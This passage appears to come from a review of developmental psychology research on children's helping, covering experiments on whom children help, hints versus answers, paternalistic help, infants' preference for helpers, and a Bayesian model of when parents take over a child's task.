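In one follow-up experiment, 23 of 25 four-year-olds correctly said that the less able child needed more help. But when the experimenter asked 23 of these 25 whom they would want to help, only eight chose that child. Another eight said both, four chose the abler child, and three didn't know. In a second follow-up, 28 four-year-olds learned that one of the rooms was empty, and 23 of them never touched its lever. The four-year-olds seem to have known who needed help and how to give it, but they did not seem to act on this knowledge. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues found a similar gap in three-year-olds, who could recognise effective help but did not reliably give it.

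Another possible explanation is that the four-year-olds took what they heard literally and thought that people should get equal shares. They heard that each beep helped a little, but not that a beep was worth more to the child who was struggling, so they would have divided their pushes equally. Children in the other two studies could not divide their help, because one study had only one drumstick to hand over and in the other the puppet could help only one friend. This may be why children of three and four favoured the needier person in those studies but not in this one.

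Young children may also give more weight to people they admire. Sierksma and Shutts cite evidence that children like competent people. They also cite a 2016 study by Kim and others in which three- to six-year-olds chose to teach a knowledgeable person more often than someone who lacked the information. The learner-utility model implies the opposite, because people gain nothing from being taught what they already know.

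### The cause of the failure

A child who has decided to help still has to find out what went wrong. Bridgers and Gweon argued in 2018 that this is part of knowing how to help, and an earlier experiment tested whether two- and three-year-olds could do it.

Bridgers, Altman and Gweon (2017), in *How can I help?*, let 52 children explore three identical-looking toys, each with a yellow button on one side and a red one on the other. The yellow button played music on two toys and did nothing on the third, and the red buttons never worked. An adult who had been out of the room then came back, picked a toy, pressed the button on top and got no music. For half the children the top button was yellow, so her toy was the broken one, and for the other half it was red, so she had pressed the wrong button. She set her toy apart from a tray holding the other two and asked the child to help her play music.

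When the adult had picked the broken toy, 19 of 26 children (73%) went to the tray first, compared with 7 of 26 (27%) when she had pressed the wrong button. Her failure looked the same to both groups except for the colour of the button, so the children must have worked out its cause from what they had learned about the toys.

Expected utility explains the first of these results better than the second. If the adult had the broken toy, it could never play music, while both toys on the tray would. If she had pressed the wrong button, each of the three toys had a two-thirds chance of playing music once someone turned it over, so hers was no better than the others. Most children still went to her toy. Bridgers and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought she wanted that particular toy to work, or that changing one thing at a time would show them why she had failed, neither of which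 concerns the odds of hearing music.

The experiment also can't show whether the children meant to teach. A two-year-old who turns the toy over and presses the yellow button in front of an adult both plays the music for her and shows her how to play it. In the puzzle-box example, the sister could help her brother without teaching him by opening the box while he looked away.

### Overriding a request

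The adult with the musical toys asked for a result and let the children decide how to produce it. People often ask for a particular means instead, which may be the wrong one. Psychologists call help "paternalistic helping" when it serves a person's aim or interests but differs from what she asked for.

Martin and Olson (2013), in *When kids know better*, found that by the age of three, children asked for an object that doesn't work will often give a working one instead. According to Nicholson, in *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*, 58 three-year-olds first examined objects that worked and objects that did not, such as a real phone and a toy one, or a working marker and a dried-up one. An adult then said that she wanted to pour water, write a note, put the note on a wall or make a phone call, and asked for a particular object. Yale Daily News reports that when she asked for one that didn't work,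 children gave her the working one more than two-thirds of the time.

BPS Research Digest (2013) reports that children gave an adult the broken object she asked for when it suited her unusual purpose, which suggests that they do not simply dislike handing over broken things. Martin and Olson also found that children warned an adult, without being asked, when she was about to use an object that did not suit her goal.

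In terms of utility, the adult values the call and the phone is only a means to it, so her request is useful mainly as evidence of what she is trying to do. The child should override the request if he knows better than she does which phone works, but not if he is only guessing, because people usually know more about their own purposes and tools than a three-year-old does.

A harder case is when a person really wants what she asks for but it would be bad for her. Martin, Lin and Olson (2016) tested this with 100 five-year-olds in *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*. When chocolate would make the recipient sick, children refused her request for it and gave her fruit snacks instead, but they did not give carrots in its place. A child who cared only about her health would have given either substitute. These children seem to have also cared about her enjoyment, or to have thought that her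 wishes should count in themselves.

Hepach and colleagues (2019) cite both studies as evidence that children aged three and five care about other people's long-term well-being. The studies do show that children look past what a person asks for, but not very far into the future. The adult wants to use the phone now, and the sickness would presumably follow soon after the chocolate. Neither study tested whether children would deny someone an easy success now so that she would have a skill later.

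### Hints and answers

Direct help gives the learner the answer or the finished task, while indirect help gives a hint or a question and leaves the learner to finish. Sierksma (2023), in *Children perpetuate competence-based inequality when they help peers*, ran three experiments on how Dutch children see this difference and act on it.

In the first experiment, 253 children aged six to nine at a science museum in Amsterdam watched three animated videos in which two groups worked on a puzzle, a word game or an art project. An adult gave one group a hint and the other the correct answer. After each video, some of the children said which group would learn more, and the others said which group was smarter.

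Children generally said that the group with the hint would learn more. In Sierksma's statistical model, a typical child of about six and a half gave this answer 77% of the time, and a typical child of nearly nine gave it 94% of the time. The older children also thought that the group with the hint was smarter (80%), while the younger ones had no clear view (52%).

In the second experiment, 80 children aged seven to nine acted as quizmasters for two fictitious peers. Each quizmaster overheard an experimenter tell one peer that she had done well on the last quiz, and tell the other that it had been hard and she had got few answers right. Both peers then asked for help five times, and each time the quizmaster pressed a button to send either a hint or the answer. The instructions said that a hint would teach someone how to solve the puzzles and that an answer would let her continue with the quiz.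 The quizmasters also knew that the puzzles were all similar and that the peers would get no help in the second round.

The third experiment repeated this with 41 children and a maths quiz, and the experimenter stressed that the first round was for practice. The percentages for the maths quiz come from *Can Helping Someone Ever Be a Bad Thing?* (2024), Sierksma's article for young readers, while those for each peer in the puzzle quiz are calculated from her statistical model. The same calculation for the maths quiz comes within two percentage points of the published figures.

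| Quiz | Children | Hints to the strong peer | Hints to the weak peer | Hints overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 80 | about 76% | about 61% | 68% |
| Maths | 41 | 71% | 53% | 62% |

Weak peers got slightly more hints than answers even in the maths quiz, but fewer hints than strong peers. Out of five requests in that quiz, the weak peer received about 2.4 answers and the strong peer about 1.4.

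Sierksma ruled out some simple explanations. Children thought the two peers were equally nice. More than 90% said that people learn more from hints than from answers, so they had not misunderstood the two kinds of help. On average, they also thought the weak peer could improve. They thought her ability was more likely to change than the strong peer's, and that she would do well if she moved to a school where pupils practised these puzzles a lot.

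*The unintended negative consequences of help in childhood* (Sierksma and Shutts, 2025) suggests that parents may sometimes give direct help because they are in a hurry. Hurry can't be the reason here, because a hint and an answer each took one button press.

### Why weak peers got more answers

Children may know hints teach more but not take this into account when they help. Sierksma suggests that they may have felt sorry for the weak peer and wanted to make the quiz easier for her. In the puzzle experiment, 72% of children thought people would be happier with an answer than with a hint, so a child who mainly wanted to be kind had a reason to give the answer.

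The other possibility is that the children did consider later learning but thought the weak peer couldn't use a hint, so it wouldn't help her in this round or the next. Sierksma says adults probably reason this way when they give more hints to people they consider competent.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how this could be a good reason. Let V be the value to the peer of getting the current question right, L the value of what she would learn for later, q the chance that a hint works, and e her effort in using it. An answer that always solves the current question but teaches nothing is worth V, and a hint is worth q × (V + L) − e. In the table, V is 10 and e is 1.

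| Peer | q | L | Value of a hint | Value of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Weak, with more to learn | 0.5 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Weak, with more to learn and less able to use a hint | 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Strong, if later learning counts for nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

A hint that works is worth more to the weak peer because she has more to learn, but it is also less likely to work, so whether she should get one depends on the size of both effects. Sierksma argues that children should give weak peers more chances to practise because they have the most to gain. This is right if a hint has a reasonable chance of working, but not if it almost never works.

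The last row of the table is evidence against the strongest version of the first explanation. If children placed no value on later learning, they would have no reason in this model to send hints, but more than 60% of the help they sent was hints. They may have had some other reason to like hints, such as having heard at school that giving away answers is a kind of cheating. More likely, they placed some value on later learning, but no more for the weak peer than for the strong one.

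The experiments measured which kind of help children thought people learn more from in general, but not their estimates of q, the chance that this particular peer could solve this particular puzzle with a hint. A child may believe that a peer would improve after years at a school with plenty of practice, and still expect her to fail this puzzle even with a hint.

The maths quiz somewhat supports the first explanation. When a round is only practice, getting the present question right should matter less and learning should matter more. If V falls from 10 to 2, a hint to the weak peer in the second row of the table is worth 5 and an answer is worth 2, so even a hint that works only half the time is clearly better. Children who were thinking about the next round should have sent more hints in the maths quiz than in the puzzle quiz. In fact, children sent slightly fewer, and the difference between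 the two peers was no smaller. But maths may have seemed harder than puzzles, which would lower q, and the two quizzes had different samples. The puzzle quiz also had a second round without help, so the experimenter changed only how much she emphasised the practice.

Sierksma also found that children who thought hints teach more were no more likely to send them. We can conclude little from this, because hardly any of the children thought otherwise.

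The design may also have made children more cautious about hints than they would be in a classroom, because a quizmaster could send only one reply to each request. A child helping a classmate can give a hint and then the answer if the hint doesn't work, which removes most of the risk. Sierksma and Shutts think researchers still need to find out why children and adults give different kinds of help.

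An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting the children who act as quizmasters watch both peers solve puzzles with hints, and making the weak peer succeed as often as the strong one. If the children still sent the weak peer more answers, doubt about whether she could use a hint would not explain the difference. If the difference disappeared, that doubt would be the likely cause. But that result would not show that the children were thinking about later learning, since a hint that works also solves the current puzzle.

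The experimenter would therefore also need to tell some quizmasters that there is no second round and others that there is a long one. Children who take later learning into account should send more hints before a long second round than when there is none. If children sent the weak peer as many answers in both cases, even after seeing that hints worked for her, they would be overlooking what she could learn.

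## Studies of how children judge help

What children do can be a poor guide to what they understand. The children who acted as quizmasters in Sierksma's experiments knew that people learn more from hints than from answers, yet they often sent answers to the peer who was struggling. Children who know how to help may also be too shy to do it or may want to do something else. To test whether children understand help at all, researchers let them watch other people and then ask who helped or what will happen next. Babies can't answer, so researchers measure which character they look at longer or reach for.

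Judging help requires less of a child than giving it. In the formula for second-order goals, a judge only has to estimate how much an action raises the learner's utility. A helper must also think of the action and care enough about the gain to make the effort. A correct judgement can therefore show that a child has a concept of help, but not that the concept guides what she does. It may not even show that she has the concept if she could have found the right answer more simply, for example by picking whichever character moved in time with the other.

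### Helping the one who needs it more

*Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes three experiments with 94 toddlers aged 16 months. In the first, two red circles each pushed a boulder up a hill of medium slope while a square and a triangle looked on. Each circle then faced a new hill, one much steeper and the other much shallower, and a boulder rolled down each hill. The square helped one circle and the triangle helped the other. An experimenter who had not seen these events held out paper copies of the two helpers and asked each toddler which one they liked. Fifteen of 20 reached for the helper from the steep hill (p = 0.041). If only 14 had done so, p would have been about 0.12, so the finding relies heavily on the other two experiments.

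The researchers ran those over video calls and measured how long toddlers looked at each helper in a 30-second clip.

| What the toddlers had watched | Looking at the helper in the harder case | Looking at the helper in the easier case | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles trying to climb a steep hill and a shallow one | 13.8 s | 10.7 s | 0.015 |
| The same hills, but the square and triangle pushed only boulders and helped nobody | 11.7 s | 12.6 s | 0.46 |
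| A weak circle and a strong one on equal hills | 14.2 s | 10.5 s | below 0.001 |

The result in the second row rules out the idea that toddlers just like characters who take on hard work. In the third experiment, the hills and boulders were the same for both circles, but toddlers had seen one circle push a much larger boulder than the other circle did. The standardised effects in the first and third rows were 0.80 and 0.89, large for research on toddlers. Toddlers did not look longer at either kind of help while it was happening, so surprise does not explain their preferences.

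The researchers suggest that toddlers compared how much each circle would gain from help. If, to use invented numbers, the climb takes 8 units of effort on the steep hill and 2 on the shallow one, a push that halves the effort saves the circle on the steep hill 4 units and the other circle 1.

The researchers also consider whether toddlers were responding to reward. A circle that struggles up a steep hill may seem to want the top more, as ten-month-olds infer in other experiments, so toddlers may have liked the helper who brought the bigger reward within reach. The researchers reply that each circle faced only its own hill and never looked at the other, so it had not chosen a hard climb over an easy one. In the third experiment, the hills were equally steep and the boulders appeared only after the circles had started climbing. This argument is good but incomplete, since the weak circle kept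 trying even though the boulder was heavy for it, and a toddler could take that as a sign of how much it wanted to succeed.

Both readings assume that toddlers think about the size of a gain. But the circle at the shallow hill had already climbed a steeper one, so toddlers may have noticed only that it would succeed without help and the other circle would fail. The researchers accept this possibility. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues similarly point out that in experiments of this kind, people are also more likely to fail the harder task.

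A toddler who admired effort would also prefer helpers who push someone weak or push someone up a steep hill, since both presumably take more work. Young children do consider the helper's effort in some judgements. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz in which two-year-olds thought a competent character who refused to help was less nice than an incompetent one who refused, presumably because helping would have been harder for the incompetent one. To show that toddlers value the recipient's gain, an experiment would have to keep the helper's effort the same.

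### Whether infants represent utilities

These experiments build on a claim that babies under one favour helpers. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants aged six and ten months who watched a puppet fail to climb a hill later reached for the character who had bumped it up rather than the one who had bumped it down. Critics replied that the climber bounced in some of these events, and that babies like any character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against social cues and concluded that the babies' preference depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal, not on whether it bounced.

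Other laboratories have had trouble finding the preference. In a 2011 study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another to open a box. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice to reproduce this result, with a different group of experimenters each time, and could not. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

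Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*) acknowledge these failures and another involving dozens of laboratories and hundreds of infants. They reply that the preference is still robust in pooled estimates that include the failures. In their own study, 11-month-olds looked longer at a puppet who returned a lost ball than at one who took it away. But if researchers publish successes more readily than failures, pooled estimates will be too high, a problem that a large joint study avoids. The failures mostly concern reaching, so looking may be a more sensitive measure. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, an overview of a decade of such joint studies, concludes that some findings about infants replicate well and others do not, and that larger samples alone cannot fix the limitations of current methods.

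The same 11-month-olds did much worse when a puppet was inconsistent. When a puppet acted one way four times and the opposite way once, there was mixed evidence that infants favoured the more helpful puppet if the opposite act came last, and no evidence if it came first. An infant who added up the good each puppet had done would still have favoured the one that helped four times out of five.

Even if the preference is real, it may have nothing to do with utility. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents who help others* (Woo and Spelke, 2023) lists other differences between the helping and hindering scenes in earlier studies. The character in need sometimes looked pleased only when it received help, and the helper often copied its movements or moved in time with it.

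Copying alone can attract babies. In *Third-Party Preferences for Imitators in Preverbal Infants*, Powell and Spelke (2018) showed babies aged four to five and a half months a cartoon character that jumped and made a sound. One of two other characters answered with the same sound and the other with a different one. When an experimenter then held up figures of the two responders, 24 babies looked at the imitator for 6.7 seconds on average and at the other for 4.4. In another version, some of the 48 babies first saw the original character approach each of the other two, and those babies showed no preference. When the researchers reversed the roles, 72 babies looked about equally at a character that had been copied and one that had not (6.4 and 6.0 seconds), although they had heard the copied sound more often. Babies therefore seem to like imitators because they copy, rather than because a repeated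 sound is familiar.

According to *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions*, 12-month-olds also reach for imitators. Powell and Spelke point out that a puppet who helps another up a hill also copies its movement up the hill, and report that the copying in simple acts of helping is enough to produce the preference for helpers. On this account, a baby who reaches for the helper may just be choosing a character that pays attention to others.

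The account also fits the experiments in which Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues found no concept of helping in 12-month-olds. In these experiments, one agent moved an obstacle out of the way of another that was heading for a strawberry, so neither copied the other. Besides the comparison with an irrelevant obstacle, the researchers ran a version in which the helper could open a door on either a short path or a longer one. The 24 infants in that version looked for 17.8 seconds when the helper opened the short path and 20.8 seconds when it opened the long one. The Bayes factor was 0.54, which is hardly evidence either way. Infants had much clearer expectations about an agent's own effort, with a Bayes factor of 324 for the needless detour.

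But imitation isn't the only explanation for these results. The agent could have reached the strawberry by some path in every version, so an infant who thought of help as turning failure into success would also have had no reason to distinguish the events.

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues argue that accounts based on imitation are unlikely to explain young children's more sophisticated moral judgements, and don't explain how children later come to recognise help in which the two people do different things, as when one opens a box and the other takes out the toy. The second objection could be answered with a theory of learning, since a baby could well start with something simple and learn the rest. The first is stronger at 16 months, because both helpers on the hills pushed in the direction their circle was trying to go, so copying cannot explain why toddlers preferred one of them.

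There is therefore good evidence that infants track one agent's costs, but little evidence that they think of a helper as raising someone else's utility. The toddler experiments are the best evidence for an early form of that idea, though toddlers could have responded the same way if they merely recognized that one circle would fail without help. Powell later proposed that valuing another person's goals is central to friendship, and copying might be an early clue to who values whose goals.

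A better test would show toddlers two agents who will both succeed without help. One helper would clear a stone to save the first agent a long detour, and another would clear a stone to save the second agent a short detour, with equal effort and no copying. Toddlers who preferred the first helper would have to be thinking about how much of a detour each helper saved.

### Recognising help without giving it

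By the age of three, children can answer questions, so researchers can test how the same child gives help and judges it. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues did this with 64 Hungarian-speaking three-year-olds over video calls. In the first two trials, rocks blocked a short path and a long one, and the child chose which rock to move for a character who wanted an apple. In the last two, other characters moved rocks, and the child said which of them had helped.

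| Trial | Children who chose the more helpful option | 89% interval for the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to reach a single apple | 58.7% | 47–73% |
| Helping when each path led to an apple | 45.3% | 33–57% |
| Judging a helper against a character who moved an irrelevant rock | 61.4% | 51–75% |
| Judging a helper against a hinderer | 64.1% | 54–78% |

The children did better overall at judging help than at helping, but the rates in the first and third rows are almost the same, and only one of the intervals excludes 50%. Most of the gap comes from the trial with two apples, in which either rock opened the way to an apple.

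The two tasks also differed in what counted as correct. A child who moved the wrong rock still helped, but less, whereas a character who moved an irrelevant rock did not help at all. A fairer comparison would have asked children which of two characters had helped more when both had helped. The judging trials always came last, so children may have learned from seeing the results of their own choices.

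Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues suggest other reasons why the children did not choose the shorter path, besides the possibility that any improvement satisfied them. Three-year-olds may have trouble comparing two things that might happen, whereas in the judging trials they saw actions that had already happened. They may also have pictured themselves beside the more distant rock and picked the one nearest to them. In other studies, children often know what is right but act differently because doing it would go against their own interests. Here both rocks were equally easy to move, so selfishness doesn't explain the result.

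The judgements were also shaky. When one character had moved an irrelevant rock, 33 of the 64 children first said that both characters had helped. Only four said so when the second character had blocked the path. Many three-year-olds may therefore use "help" for any well-meant action near someone with a goal. The researchers add that adults may encourage this by praising children for "helping" when the children have only made more work.

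Even so, these judgements are evidence against the idea that children think of help only as turning failure into success. The children had seen the character walk round the wall to reach an apple, so he could have managed alone, yet they tended to pick the one who shortened his path. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues conclude that preschoolers have the full concept of help, but with rates barely above 60%, it would be safer to say that some preschoolers do.

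Children who were better at judging were not reliably better at helping. The estimated correlation was 0.17, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.72, and two trials of each kind are too few to tell whether the skills are related.

### Giving help without expecting it

Three-year-olds in Martin and Olson's experiments usually handed over a working object when an adult asked for a broken one. Yang and Liberman (2025), in *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, tested whether children expect others to do the same. They told 145 children aged 3 to 12 a story about Taylor, who has two cups and has seen that one has a hole. Alex, who doesn't know about the hole, asks for that cup. When Alex wanted to drink water, 48 of 71 children (68%) predicted that Taylor would give the intact cup instead. When Alex wanted to keep a ball from rolling away, which either cup could do, 31 of 74 (42%) predicted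 this.

Younger children were less likely than older ones to expect the cup that didn't leak. Yang and Liberman suggest that younger children may not keep track of what Alex doesn't know, or may not compare what Taylor did with what Taylor could have done. A child handing over a cup herself has an easier task, because she knows which cup leaks and can pick the other without thinking about what one person believes about another.

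A second study, with 357 children, varied whether Taylor and Alex were classmates, friends or enemies. Alex always wanted water. Children predicted the sound cup 60% of the time for classmates, 58% for friends and 38% for enemies. The result for friends was not reliably different from chance, but it was nearly the same as for classmates, so there is little reason to think that children expect less of friends than of classmates. Older children distinguished more sharply between classmates and enemies.

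In the formula for second-order goals, an enemy's weight on Alex's utility might be zero or negative. Both cups are equally easy to hand over, so a Taylor who doesn't care has no preference, while a Taylor who wants Alex to fail gives the leaky one. About 62% of children predicted that an enemy would give the leaky cup. This may not mean they expected ill will, because 58% of children in the first study predicted the requested cup when either would work, and children may expect a similar rate from a person who just does as he is told. Yang and Liberman also lean towards the view that children think enemies are not especially motivated to help, rather than wanting to do harm.

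The children's ratings of Taylor followed a different pattern from their predictions. Whatever the relationship, they rated giving the intact cup as more helpful than giving the broken one. The difference was about 2.2 points on a six-point scale at the average age of nearly seven, and it grew by about half a point with each year of age. Children can therefore think that an action is the helpful one and still not expect a particular person to do it, so their predictions about an enemy reflect their view of the enemy as well as their view of help.

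### Judging teachers

In *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) studied whether children aged three to seven notice when a teacher gives a lesson without thinking about the pupil, even if the lesson is correct. The children watched videos of two teachers commenting on three pupils' drawings. One teacher gave every pupil the same advice, such as to colour inside the lines, and the other gave each pupil different advice. The teachers wore face masks so that the researchers could use the same footage with different soundtracks. The children then said which teacher was not really thinking about the pupils and which they would rather learn from.

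Children with a better theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think and want, were better at identifying the teacher who gave advice without much thought, even after the researchers controlled for age. This makes sense, because the children never saw the drawings and could not tell whose advice was more useful. The repeated advice would have been right if all three pupils had coloured outside the lines. Children who preferred the other teacher were judging how carefully she had worked out what each pupil needed, not how much the pupils gained. The question about careful thinking may also have prompted them to judge this way, and Bass and colleagues acknowledge that a more neutral wording was possible.

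The researchers also hoped to link these judgements to how children explore a toy after a lesson. In their online version of the toy task, teaching did not have its usual effect on exploration, so the task could not test this link well.

Other evidence connects judging and teaching more closely. In a 2019 study that Bass and colleagues describe, children spent six weeks practising, with feedback, how to choose evidence for other people. Their theory of mind improved, but a comparison group's did not. Bass and colleagues also note that children tend to teach in ways that match what they look for in a teacher. For example, as they grow older they teach for longer, and they prefer to learn from teachers who give more information. A child's standards for a teacher may therefore be a better guide to her own teaching than her judgments about rocks and apples are to her helping, although these comparisons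 are between different groups of children.

### Help that nobody asked for

Almost all these studies treat help as good and have children find more of it. Two others come closer to addressing when a helper should hold back.

Kim, Sodian and Paulus (2014), in *Does he need help or can he help himself?*, showed 51 German children six short puppet scenes. In one, a puppet hanging out washing dropped a clothespin and could not reach it, while a second puppet watched. The experimenter asked, without mentioning help, how the story should go on. In 44% of all the children's answers the second puppet helped, and in another 44% the first puppet managed alone or tried to.

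The 3.5-year-olds predicted help more often than self-reliance, and more often than the 4.5-year-olds did (p = 0.02). The 4.5- and 5.5-year-olds predicted help and self-reliance about equally often. Age accounted for about 16% of the variation in answers, but each group had only 15 to 20 children, and the difference between the youngest and oldest was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

Kim and colleagues suggest that older children think more about what a person can do for himself, and may value independence because they are gaining it. The 4.5-year-olds did tend to justify their answers by what the puppets could do. The 3.5-year-olds may also expect help because people still help them so often. In the learner-utility model, the older children may have given the puppet a higher chance of succeeding alone, so that help would add less. But the children were predicting what would happen, so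 saying that the puppet would pick up the clothespin does not show that they thought the other puppet was right not to help.

Social psychologists have long known that adults may resent help they did not ask for, because it implies that the helper thinks they are less able. In *Intuitions about prosocial backfiring*, Parece, Ullman and Schulz (2025) tested whether children know this. Thirty children aged six and seven heard six stories in which a child struggled with a task and another child helped without being asked. In half the stories the struggling child was an expert, for instance someone who kicked a football every day, and in the other half a beginner. After each story, children said which character was better at the task and rated how upset the struggling child would be on a four-point scale.

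The children expected the experts to be more upset than the beginners. The odds of a higher rating were 3.4 times as great for experts (95% interval 1.7 to 6.7). On a scale from 0 to 3, however, the average ratings were only 0.9 for experts and 0.5 for beginners, so on average the children expected even experts to be no more than a little upset. They could not use the scale to say that someone would be pleased.

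The 30 children aged four and five showed no reliable difference in how much upset they expected from experts and beginners (odds ratio 1.4, interval 0.75 to 2.7). They often did not accept that a beginner would be less able, and rated the two characters as equals in 31% of the stories about beginners, compared with 8% among the older children. When the researchers used each child's own view of who was better, the younger children's odds of expecting upset were 3.9 times as high when they thought the recipient was better than the helper as when they thought the reverse, close to the older children's 4.4.

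Parece and colleagues advise caution about the younger group, because 13 more children failed the practice questions and many of that age could not use the scale. The younger children who remained may have been unusually capable. The results also do not show that the understanding emerges at six, since the effect of expertise did not differ reliably between the age groups. Every child had to say who was better at the task just before rating the upset, which may have suggested that the two were connected.

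If children are right about this, models of helping also need to include the offence that unrequested help can cause. Suppose a task is worth 10 to each of two people, a beginner has a 30% chance of managing it alone and an expert a 90% chance, and help ensures success. Help then adds 7 to the beginner's expected reward and 1 to the expert's. If the offence subtracts 0.5 for the beginner and 1.5 for the expert, the beginner still gains 6.5 but the expert loses 0.5. The helper should therefore leave the expert alone, even if the expert would learn nothing from trying.

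The kind of help probably matters too, but the stories did not specify it. Parece and colleagues suggest that taking over may be more insulting than giving a hint, because it leaves the other person nothing to do, or that a hint may be more insulting to an expert, because it treats him as needing a lesson. They also leave open whether children ever hold back from helping for fear of causing offence. An experimenter could test this by letting children watch an expert and a beginner struggle with the same task and recording whom they help when neither has asked.

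## Sessions with parents and a model of when they take over

Parents decide many times a day how long to watch a child struggle with a shoe or a zip before doing it themselves. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) presents the most explicit model of this decision. None of the experiments with children posed quite the same problem. The children chose whom to help, or whether to send a hint or an answer, but they never had to watch someone fail, reconsider that person's chances and decide whether to let them try again.

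Earlier research mostly treated the tendency to take over as a lasting trait of the parent and linked it to anxiety, a view of the world as threatening, and societies with high income inequality or strong pressure to do well at school. Shachnai and colleagues don't dispute these links but argue that the same parent also takes over in some situations and not in others. A father who knows that his daughter can dress herself may still do it for her when they are late. The decision matters because preschoolers whose parents often take over tend to persist less, among other drawbacks.

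### The takeover model

Suppose the boy's mother is watching him at the puzzle box. In the takeover model, she decides each second whether to let him continue or take over. If he continues, he opens the box in that second with probability p, where p is his skill at the box. His skill stays the same however long he tries, and she can't see it. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning a series of choices by someone who can't observe everything the results depend on.

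Shachnai and colleagues represent her belief about p as a Beta distribution, a curve over all the values p could take. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. The curve's average, α/(α + β), is her estimate of his chance of success in the next second. If α and β are both 1, she thinks every value of p is equally likely, and her estimate is 1/2. Each failure then adds 1 to β, so her estimate drops to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5. A success would add 1 to α, but it also ends the episode, so she never uses the updated estimate.

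If the boy opens the box himself, the parent receives r_success, which covers the open box, what he learns and his pride in having done it. If she takes over, she receives r_takeover, which is smaller because the box is open but he did not open it. She loses r_c in time and frustration for each second she waits. These are all her own rewards and costs, although they may reflect what she wants for him. The formula for second-order goals kept the learner's utility and the helper's cost separate, whereas this model adds them together.

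With m for her current estimate, the value to her of letting him continue is:

V_continue = −r_c + m × r_success + (1 − m) × V_next

V_next is the value of the parent's situation after one more failure, which depends in turn on the value after the failure following that. Shachnai and colleagues therefore work backwards from a point so late that the parent will certainly have taken over, where the value is exactly r_takeover. From there they calculate the value one failure earlier, then two failures earlier, and so on back to the start. At each point the parent chooses whichever is worth more, waiting or taking over. Problems of this kind are usually too hard to solve exactly, but this one is easy because only β changes.

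### How long to wait

A simple rule follows from the recursion, though the paper does not state it. Suppose the mother plans to take over if her son fails once more. V_next is then r_takeover, and waiting one more second is worthwhile if:

m ≥ r_c / (r_success − r_takeover)

She only has to look one second ahead, because failures can only lower her estimate of his chance. If one more second isn't worth waiting now, no later second will be. If it is, she can wait that second and then decide again. She therefore stands back as long as her estimate is at least what she loses by waiting divided by the extra value she places on his doing it himself.

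In an example with invented numbers, the parent starts with α and β at 1 and loses 0.9 for each second she waits. The child succeeding on his own is worth 10 to her and taking over is worth 6, a premium of 4, so she waits as long as her estimate is at least 0.9/4 = 0.225.

| Failures so far | Her estimate of his chance | Value of waiting | Value of taking over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 7.35 | 6 | Wait |
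| 1 | 0.33 | 6.5 | 6 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.1 | 6 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.20 | 5.9 | 6 | Take over |

The mother takes over after three failures. If the boy's own success were worth 20 to her, the premium would be 14 and the threshold about 0.064, so she would take over only after 14 failures. A mother might add 10 to the premium if the boy were going to meet the box ten more times, because in the earlier puzzle-box example each later opening yielded 9 if he had found the catch and 8 if his sister had to open the box for him.

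How often a mother takes over depends on her child's actual skill as well as her patience. If the child's true chance of success each second is p, the probability that she takes over is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of failures she will accept. When p is 0.2, a mother who gives up after three failures takes over 51% of the time, and one who gives up after 14 does so 4% of the time.

The parent's patience also depends on how firmly she holds her starting belief. With α and β both at 5, her first estimate is still one in two, but each failure lowers it less, and she waits for 13 failures instead of three. A parent who has seen her child manage many similar boxes should therefore be much slower to step in than one who is only guessing, even if both give the same starting odds.

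The paper is slightly inconsistent about when r_c, the cost of waiting, applies. In the text it applies when the child fails, but in the equation it applies to every attempt, including the one that succeeds. Applying it only to failures would lower the threshold to r_c / (r_success − r_takeover + r_c), which is 0.18 with the first set of numbers, and the mother would wait for one more failure. The difference hardly matters when r_c is small.

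### Sixty families and a set of hockey clothes

Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with what parents did while their children put on hockey clothes. They recruited 60 parents of four- and five-year-olds at an urban children's museum. They chose hockey clothes because parents often take over when preschoolers get dressed, and because few preschoolers have worn shinguards and a chestguard before. The outfit took 11 steps, such as holding a shinguard against the leg or fastening a strap, and they counted how many the parent did for the child.

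An experimenter told the families that they would play a game and that the child had to dress up first, so that parents would not think the study was about dressing. She showed them how to put the clothes on and left them with a mirror and pictures of the finished outfit. Before starting, each parent read a "Fun Fact". The researchers randomly assigned 30 parents to a Learning group, who read that putting on clothes helps children develop life skills such as problem-solving and self-confidence, and 30 to a control group, who read that putting on clothes makes the museum visit more engaging.

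The researchers measured the difficulty of each step by timing 20 other children who got dressed without help. They measured parents' beliefs with a questionnaire after the session, in which parents rated their child's ability to put on clothes on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Predictor of a takeover | Coefficient | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent thinks the child more capable | −1.06 | −1.46 to −0.68 | below 0.001 |
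| Step takes children longer | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.68 | below 0.001 |
| Note about learning | −0.47 | −0.87 to −0.10 | 0.013 |

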